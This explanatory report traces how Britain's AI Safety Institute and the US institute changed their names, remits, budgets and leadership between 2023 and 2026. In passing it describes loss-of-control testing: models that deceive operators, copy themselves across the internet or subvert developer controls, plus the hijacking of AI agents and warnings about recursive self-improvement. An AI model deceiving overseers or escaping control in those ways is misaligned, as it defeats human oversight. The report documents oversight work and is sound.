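# Have government AI safety institutes drifted from catastrophic risk towards security and innovation?

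## What is an AI safety institute, and what would count as drift?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their possible dangers, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The United States announced one on 1 November 2023, and Britain launched its own the next day, at the end of an AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. Other governments followed, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten more countries, including France and Japan.

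Of the two original institutes, the British one (AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one is on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. To judge whether their work also changed, one has to know what the founders wanted it to achieve, and they had several goals.

They did agree on why a public tester should exist. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, pointed out that only the organisations developing AI were then testing its safety, and said that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers put before Parliament at the launch, adds that companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that only a government could test for some dangers to national security, because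 the testers would need very sensitive knowledge.

### The British institute

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different job. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, put £100 million into the taskforce in April 2023. (Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task.) The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* put growth first. The taskforce would build "sovereign" British capability, spend its money on infrastructure and public-service procurement, and spread a technology that might triple national productivity growth. Safety mattered too, largely because businesses and the public would only adopt systems they trusted.

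The emphasis moved within weeks. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the taskforce as leading "vital AI safety research". On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk from systems that could threaten public safety and global security. Hogarth's first progress report (2023) gave examples: a model that nears human skill at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that gets better at modelling biology could increase biological threats.

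Security officials were involved from the beginning. Hogarth's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. It also included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). The outside partners also had varied specialties. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to replicate themselves autonomously. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and the Collective Intelligence Project was to help with "social evaluations".

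When Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, he described its range as running from "social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme risks of all". He raised the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI completely, but called it unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it. He also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported some experts' complaint that he was dwelling on speculative disasters and neglecting the harm AI was already doing.

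The founding paper turned that range into a work programme. It gives the mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and it sets out four areas for early tests:

- **Dual-use capabilities.** Could a model help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons, misuse biology or chemistry, or run a disinformation campaign?
- **Societal impacts.** This covers bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological effects, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
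- **System safety and security.** How easily can an attacker break a model's safeguards or steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model?
- **Loss of control.** Can a model deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people try to intervene?

On a fair count, two of the four are chiefly about catastrophe, one is about the defences against it, and one is about other kinds of harm. The paper also contains the sentence "Both AI safety and security are in scope", and a promise that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption", so neither "security" nor "adoption" is a new word when it appears in a later AISI document.

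The taskforce's other work, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI therefore began as the safety part of a growth project, separated from the rest. A later turn towards growth looks like a return to the project's original aims if measured from April 2023, but like a departure if measured from November 2023. November is the fairer starting point because ministers then created a permanent institution with its own mission.

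### The American institute

The US institute began with *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The first of the order's eight principles is safety and security. The others cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership.

One narrow and quite strict part of this broad document deals with catastrophe. Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. He told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of such models report their training plans, how they protected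 the weights, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. Until officials settled on better criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

That binding duty lay with the Secretary of Commerce, and the institute's own mandate was less binding. The department placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gives it the lead on "AI safety and trust, particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) mentions "dangerous capabilities"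 in one clause, then gives a longer list of subjects on which the institute would advise regulators: authenticating human-made content, watermarking AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy.

In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, published a strategy for the institute. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* quotes her as saying "Safety fosters innovation". The American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) summarized the scope as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

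Catastrophe therefore took up a larger share of the British plan than of the American one, which leaned towards standards and public trust. So an institute could drop its work on bias, and with it part of its founding purpose, and still do as much about catastrophic risk as before, whereas dropping its work on loss of control would mean doing less.

### From access to report

Neither institute could order a company to hand over an unreleased model. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release, has therefore depended on the developer's agreement.

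In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda would give the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". They are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. When a model is nearly ready, the company lets the government's testers use it.

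The British founding paper is more explicit about how models are tested. Some tests measure what a model can do for a malicious user. Others test its safeguards, either through automated and human attacks on the whole system or by examining one protective component closely. A third kind looks for abilities that could make the model itself a threat, such as deceiving its overseers. The UK government admitted that testers can underestimate a model, a weakness it called the evaluation-capability gap. A reassuring result may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to draw out an ability.

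The findings go to the developer before anyone else. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the US institute meant to give both companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with its British counterpart on recommendations. The company decides what to fix and whether to release the system. AISI's founders said the institute would not label any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Finally, the institute reports the results in whatever form it chooses. The British government promised to share results with policymakers, other countries and the public, but only where it judged this safe and appropriate, so an outsider may see a full account, a summary or nothing.

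The sequence has produced results. AISI said in an early progress report that it had begun testing models before deployment, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way since. But the sequence can stop at the first step if AISI can't get access to a model. They recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

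### Four signs of drift

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's work away from its founding purpose, whether or not its stated purpose changes. Four signs can reveal it, though some are stronger evidence than others.

An institute's stated remit is the easiest evidence of drift to check, but also the weakest, because ministers can rewrite it without reassigning any researchers, and researchers' work can change without a rewrite. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still listed "safeguards, alignment, and control" among its research aims. This shows that work on those subjects was still permitted, but it is little evidence of how many people were doing it.

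Funding and staff numbers are harder to fake. The British baseline is the taskforce's initial £100 million, plus a promise to continue its 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed the money. Hogarth found one AI researcher in the department when he arrived in June 2023. About eleven months later, the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported over 30 technical researchers, and by October 2026 AISI claimed more than 100 technical staff. Growth on that scale rules out neglect of the institute as a whole, but not drift, because a budget can rise while the team on one subject shrinks. Settling the matter would require figures for how the institute divides its resources between subjects.

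An institute's tests and publications are the most direct evidence of its work, but a lack of publications is hard to interpret. If an institute publishes nothing on biological weapons for a year, it may have stopped testing models for that risk, it may have found something too dangerous to publish, or the developer of a model it tested may have objected.

A loss of independence, the fourth sign, has to be judged against a realistic baseline, because neither institute was ever independent of ministers. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and his taskforce was part of a ministry. AISI's own site places it in the science department, while a page on the government's main website places it in the Cabinet Office. The US institute sat in an agency of the Commerce Department. Drift would mean ministers or companies starting to decide which risks the testers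 examine or which findings they publish. The UK institute also depended on companies from the start. Its founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but conceded that the work would depend on the companies' models, and it welcomed staff on secondment from them.

### Five functions

Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, whether caused by people misusing AI or by AI systems themselves. Governing this risk takes five kinds of work, of which the founders gave the institutes some and withheld one.

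| Function | What the work consists of | Position at the founding |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Finding out whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a weapon | Central to both institutes |
| Testing safeguards and alignment | Attacking a model's protections; checking whether it deceives or resists its operators | Explicit in Britain; in the US, part of red-teaming and mitigation |
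| Warning | Telling those who decide, early enough for them to act | The UK government hoped for an "early warning system"; the White House spoke of sharing information with peer institutions |
| Setting standards | Agreeing what a sound test or an adequate safeguard looks like | The US institute's main trade; a supporting role for Britain's |
| Requiring or stopping | Obliging a developer to test, repair or hold back a model | Neither institute had this power |

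The last row limits what anyone can fairly blame on drift. If an institute finds a serious danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the institute has not drifted, because its founders never gave it the power to stop the release. In 2023, the closest thing to compulsion was the reporting duty in Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, and the Service describes the oversight in his own 2026 order as voluntary.

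### New names and new mandates

The British body went through three names between April and November 2023, and they are a poor guide to what it was doing. Its largest change of purpose, from spreading AI to studying its risks, was already under way in June, when it was still called the Foundation Model Taskforce. The November renaming hardly changed the research, since the institute was to continue the taskforce's safety research and evaluations with the same team as its core. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from one of the taskforce's own partners, concluded that the body's purpose "has always been the same", but this overlooks the April version's aim of spreading AI. A new name is therefore a reason to look at the four signs, but is not in itself evidence of drift.

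Who made the change also matters. An elected government is entitled to change what a public body is for. When it does so openly, there is a dated, written decision that a minister must answer for and voters can object to. Drift in the everyday sense happens without such a decision. A specialist leaves and nobody hires a replacement, or a company restricts the institute's access and the institute does less testing as a result, and after two years the institute no longer does something that its mission statement still mentions.

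An institute can drift and have its mandate changed at the same time, so it helps to check whether a published decision covers each change in its work. Suppose ministers announce that an institute will no longer study bias, and its bias tests end. That is a change of mandate, and the argument about it is political. If its research on loss of control also shrinks that year without any ministerial announcement, that is drift, because the decision about bias does not cover it.

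## How did Britain's AI Safety Institute become the AI Security Institute?

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech to the Munich Security Conference. A government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave the details the same day. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The institute would also assess advanced models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies. Ministers said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

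In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". (Anyone can download the weights of an open model.) He named no country, but he had begun the speech by citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof of how suddenly the technology could move.

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic. The government's new Sovereign AI unit would work with the company on using AI in public services and science. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he looked forward to exploring how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies. The government was therefore pursuing Anthropic as a possible supplier while its own institute tested the company's models.

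Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, who was still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, headed "AI Security Institute", Kyle claimed that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

### What the remit kept and lost

One can check that claim by comparing the founding paper of November 2023 with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association, was discussing by 6 May 2025.

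| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | One area of testing, "dual-use capabilities" | Two areas: cyber misuse and dual-use science |
| Other crime | No separate area | An area of its own, criminal misuse |
| Loss of control | One area of testing | One area, now called autonomous systems |
| Harm to society | One area, covering bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological effects, persuasion and democracy | Two areas, societal resilience and human influence; no mention of bias in either definition |
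| Main audience | Policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public | The British and US governments, security partners, other governments and AI developers |
| Power over developers | None | None |

Kyle's claim holds up well on catastrophic risk. The autonomous systems team studies whether a model could subvert its developer's controls, and by the time of the agenda it had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In Munich, Kyle listed how AI could undermine human control among the institute's subjects, and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. The press release leaves this subject out, and anyone who read only that would think the institute had turned entirely to weapons, hackers and criminals.

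His claim is wrong about societal harm. At the launch, ministers promised to explore "all the risks", including bias (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as research director to lead the work on societal impacts. The appointment suggests that this work was a priority. Part of it survived under other headings, since the human influence team studies how AI might manipulate, persuade or deceive people, but tests for discrimination disappeared from the list. Freedom of speech was never on the list, so Kyle removed nothing by ruling it out.

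The word "security" had also changed its meaning. In the founding paper, the UK government defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption, and "AI safety" as understanding and preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is safety work. Kyle used "security" more broadly, to mean protecting the country and its citizens from threats. Most of the AI Security Institute's work is therefore what its founders called safety, and the new name does not mean that it withdrew into cybersecurity.

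The institute had quietly dropped humanity from its mission statement before Kyle went to Munich, and shifted its focus to serving governments. The AI Safety Institute's *About us* gives the original mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team*, a page that still carries the old name, gives a different one, to equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *About* now refers to a "scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

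This matters if it affects who hears the results. Kyle told the Munich audience that Britain could not publicly discuss the results of its tests on models from around the world, but would share them with allies. The agenda's section on informing decision-makers is about governments and security partners, and says AISI cannot publish the full scope of its methods. But AISI has continued to publish a good deal, including a general report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025.

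### Ministers' reasons and the critics' replies

Kyle's first reason was that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to be doing. He also argued that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not be deciding what counts as bias. This argument has some merit, because a test for bias needs a standard of fairness, and people disagree about fairness for political reasons. But the same problem affects the research on human influence that Kyle kept, because researchers have to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation.

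His other reasons were about timing. He reported a clear upward trend over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. The government had also just published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which relied on businesses adopting AI quickly. Kyle argued that businesses would only use technology they trusted, so that "security and innovation go hand in hand". Sunak's ministers had used much the same argument in 2023.

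Critics saw other motives. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* placed the renaming amid controversy over signs that the government was reducing its focus on safety. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign a new international agreement on AI. Kyle never gave American politics as a reason for the new name, and the timing alone does not prove that it was one.

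People who wanted the institute to keep working on societal harms objected to its narrower scope. Assured (2025), a cybersecurity publication, reported experts' concern that it would no longer address bias or misinformation. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, that his department was addressing bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly).

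That is only a partial answer. The founders had wanted government researchers to test the most advanced models for discrimination before and after release. A scheme that helps people develop remedies is useful, but it does not replace a tester with access to unreleased models. The worry about misinformation was less well founded, because ministers had not ruled the subject out and the human influence team was working on related topics.

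People who feared a catastrophe complained instead about delays to regulation. In September 2025, when Kyle was about to leave the technology post, *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, an article in the London business newspaper City AM, contrasted his remark about catastrophe with the government's failure to publish even a consultation on the binding AI rules that Labour had promised. Andrea Miotti, chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, said that "every delay puts us all at risk". The article also reported that three-quarters of the public wanted the institute to have statutory powers, which it lacked.

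Kyle had in effect answered this at Munich by promising that testing would be neither a barrier to market access nor "a blocker to innovation". That would reassure a company, but not Miotti, who wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous system. Miotti's disagreement was with ministers, however, and none of this shows that AISI itself had lost interest in catastrophic risk.

The criminal misuse team could have given the institute a reason to shift away from catastrophic risk, since fraud and child abuse images are grave harms but not catastrophic ones. If the new team had to share a fixed budget with the old ones, work on catastrophic risk might have shrunk without anyone deciding that it should.

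### Money, staff and leaders

| Year | Money | Staff | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce; a conditional promise of yearly funding to the end of the decade | One AI researcher in the department in June | Ian Hogarth, chair |
| 2024 | First year covered by that promise | 23 technical researchers in February, over 30 by May | Hogarth, chair; Oliver Ilott, director; Jade Leung, chief technology officer |
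| 2025 | The government's AI plan promises to go on funding the institute | Kyle calls it the largest government team of its kind in the world | Hogarth, chair |
| 2026 | About £60 million a year, and £120 million more announced in October | Over 100 technical staff by October | Adam Beaumont, interim director; then Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors; Leung, vice-chair |

The staff numbers are more reliable than the rest of this table. AISI grew from 23 technical researchers to more than 100 technical staff in under three years. In early 2024, Hogarth was aiming for only 50 to 60 by the end of that year. Because AISI was growing when it added the criminal misuse team, the team is less likely to have displaced earlier work.

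The institute's funding is harder to trace, because ministers tend to announce money in bundles. The best guide to its yearly budget is Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which put the American centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. That implies a budget of about $80 million, or some £60 million, for AISI. The institute has kept its funding under three prime ministers, one Conservative and two Labour.

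AISI's directors have changed more often than its chair. Ilott ran the institute before the renaming. According to Wikipedia's article on the AI Security Institute, Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, was interim director in early 2026. GCHQ had been close to the taskforce from the beginning. By September de Zoete was director.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI from the start. He also made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Burnham later admitted he "had to be persuaded" to do this.

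The UK government's *Machinery of government changes* moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The same decision moved AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector there too. It also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, with a prime ministerial adviser, to unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". (AISI has not updated its own website, which is why official pages disagree about where it belongs.)

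The Institute for Government, a think tank, described how Burnham had split the old department's functions three ways, and argued that the department had "made sense". AISI itself moved intact. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* noted that two departments now governed the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million state investment scheme.

Being close to the prime minister can help an institute whose job is to warn him, but AISI now answers to a department that must also promote AI. In 2023 ministers separated the safety research from the search for public-sector uses, though both stayed within one ministry. Burnham has kept them as separate organisations but put both under the centre of government, alongside a taskforce for growth.

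### The October 2026 budget

On 24 October, four days before the annual budget, ministers announced another £120 million for AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the funding to growing alarm about AI and hacking. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and two days earlier governments and companies had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The government justified the funding primarily on economic grounds, saying that AI's economic opportunities would only come if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

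The £120 million equals about two years of AISI's existing budget. Press reports gave no period for the spending, so the yearly increase is uncertain. Eastern Eye listed the other items:

- £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats
- £65 million for biological surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence
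- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy

These items and AISI's share total £415 million, of which AISI received a little under a third. Most of the money is for protecting Britain against hackers and disease, whoever or whatever causes the harm, and a smaller part is for examining AI models.

It is too early to tell whether the Biosecurity Lab will take work from AISI, which has its own team on the misuse of biology and chemistry. Eastern Eye reported that details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge. If the lab mainly watches for outbreaks, its work would complement AISI's. If it also starts to judge which AI models pose biological risks, AISI could lose part of one of its founding subjects. That would be an open decision by ministers, and the work would continue elsewhere in government.

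### The letter of 29 November

A month after the budget, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about loss of control. He read parts of their letter aloud on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. De Zoete and Burnikell published the letter on AISI's website that day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and Downing Street put it on the government's main site (AI Security Institute, 2026).

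The directors told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. They considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement, but said that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they added that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

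LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported their conclusion that, if development continues as it is, AI's capabilities may "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They test these models, but they prefaced the conclusion with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". They did not claim that anyone had already lost control, or say when it might happen.

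AISI's founding paper had already raised this subject under loss of control. It proposed to track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which might bring rapid advances. Three years later, after a new name, a new department and several directors, the institute was telling the prime minister about the same danger.

Burnham set out his response the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four "guardrails" on which he wants countries to agree:

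1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can trust that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

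Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. In 2023, standards were only a supporting task for the institute.

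All this is quick and fairly ambitious for a prime minister who had seemed to treat AI as "largely peripheral" when he took office, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The letter was probably not the only cause. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about AI.

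The response is weaker in what it requires of companies. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but he did not say they would have to accept it. The law he promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, toughens the rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and makes them report serious attacks within 24 hours. It addresses the danger that the Department for Work and Pensions had just faced, but hardly touches the one in the directors' letter. An international agreement could go further, but it would need the consent of governments that may not want one. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

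### Drift, or a change of mandate?

The remit gives the clearest result of the four signs of drift. Ministers removed bias openly, and Kyle defended the decision to Parliament, so it was a change of mandate. Loss of control stayed in the remit, and the growth in money and staff does not suggest neglect. AISI's output supports this. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects, and in the November letter its directors used their access to the prime minister to raise the risk that the 2025 press release had left out.

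The AI Security Institute has even continued some of its work on society. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. The test covered five languages, in both text and speech.

Independence is the one sign that gives reason for concern, and most of the evidence is about who has influence over the institute. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which is supposed to drive growth. This may give ministers advice from someone who knows the dangers as they plan how to spread AI, but it also gives a senior figure at the testing institute a second job in the team that wants the technology to succeed. Such dual roles predate Burnham, as Leung had already been both the institute's chief technology officer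 and AI adviser to the previous prime minister.

OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits to use their models in the government's biosecurity work, Eastern Eye reported. The credits do not go to AISI, but they give the government another reason to stay on good terms with two developers whose models AISI tests. AISI already needs their goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

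Parliament has had some trouble getting access to AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI, waited almost two months for confirmation, and then received a date when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote. Burnham abolished AISI's department the same month the committee made its request, which may explain the delay. The delay is poor accountability, but it is not evidence that ministers were telling the testers what to find.

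The November letter is the best evidence that they were not. Two officials told Burnham, whose government wanted to promote AI, that nobody could show AI safety techniques would be good enough, and he read their words to MPs. But they wrote to him privately first, and he asked AISI to publish the letter. By then he wanted to make AI safety the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency, and the warning supported his case. The episode therefore doesn't show whether AISI would have been free to publish the letter if he had wanted to keep it private.

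## How did the US AI Safety Institute become a centre for innovation and "super intelligence"?

The US AI Safety Institute kept operating after President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, but that month the institute also announced a research partnership with Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests.

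Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, did not change the institute until June, when he "re-established" it, to use NIST's word, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said that dropping "safety" from the name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, which covers federal government technology.

### Lutnick's remit

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's six tasks. The text now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". Apart from that change, the last two tasks match a copy that Longterm Wiki made before the second renaming.

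| | US AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | The centre's remit since Lutnick |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | Lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust" | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks to examine | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Loss of control | One of three dangers that Biden's order singled out | No mention |
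| Discrimination, privacy, watermarking | Subjects on which to advise regulators | No mention |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; secure US dominance of standards |
| Power over developers | None | None |

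Lutnick cut the societal subjects much as Peter Kyle did in Britain, but he also left out loss of control, which Kyle kept. The focus on "demonstrable" risks probably explains the omission. In June 2025 testers could show that a model helped with hacking or chemistry, whereas the risk of AI systems escaping their operators' control was mostly a forecast. A remit limited to demonstrable risks poorly suits an institution meant to give early warning, because a warning is most useful before the risk can be demonstrated.

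Weapons and cyberattacks, however, feature more prominently in Lutnick's text than in the 2023 announcements. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, told a hearing that it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, which is a fair description of its testing.

It is less fair as a description of whom the centre works for. Lutnick asked the centre to examine American companies' models for dangers and also to defend those companies against foreign regulators. The two jobs can conflict, because if the centre found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign government could cite the finding as a reason to regulate.

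### Tasks from the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. NIST (2026), in slides for its advisory committee, counted itself in more than 25 of them. Several concern the centre directly or involve it:

- build and update evaluations of AI risks to national security
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate"
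- develop the science of measuring AI models, and publish guidance so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations
- help write security standards for AI data centres

The plan also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk, and to help speed up AI adoption in fields such as healthcare and energy. It recommended adding AI incidents to the government's existing emergency response procedures.

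By March 2026 the centre summed up its work in five aims, which mainly concerned trade and security. They were to support the spread of AI through the American economy, shape the international environment in favour of American AI, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries.

The same slides describe a testing programme similar to that of 2024. The centre assessed models for dangerous abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology, and tested how easily attackers could hijack AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It chaired the TRAINS taskforce, which included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health and the energy and homeland security departments. Its partners outside government included METR, a non-profit formerly known as ARC Evals, and SecureBio, which works on biological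 threats. Developers waived their terms of service so that staff could try to break the safeguards, and the centre shared the results with them in confidence.

The institute's publications had changed more than its testing. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released two joint reports on models they had examined before launch, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. NIST's list of the centre's news runs to May 2026, but the only models named in its summaries since the institute was renamed in June 2025 are from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. The centre was still testing American models, though the public was learning little about the results. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

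### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that he lasted four days. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in another direction while he was still completing the formalities of joining.

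MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time, and some officials thought this was the reason. The department did not publicly argue that a developer's recent employee should not run the body that tests its models. That argument is reasonable, but a government that excluded everyone with such a background would find it hard to hire people who understand these models.

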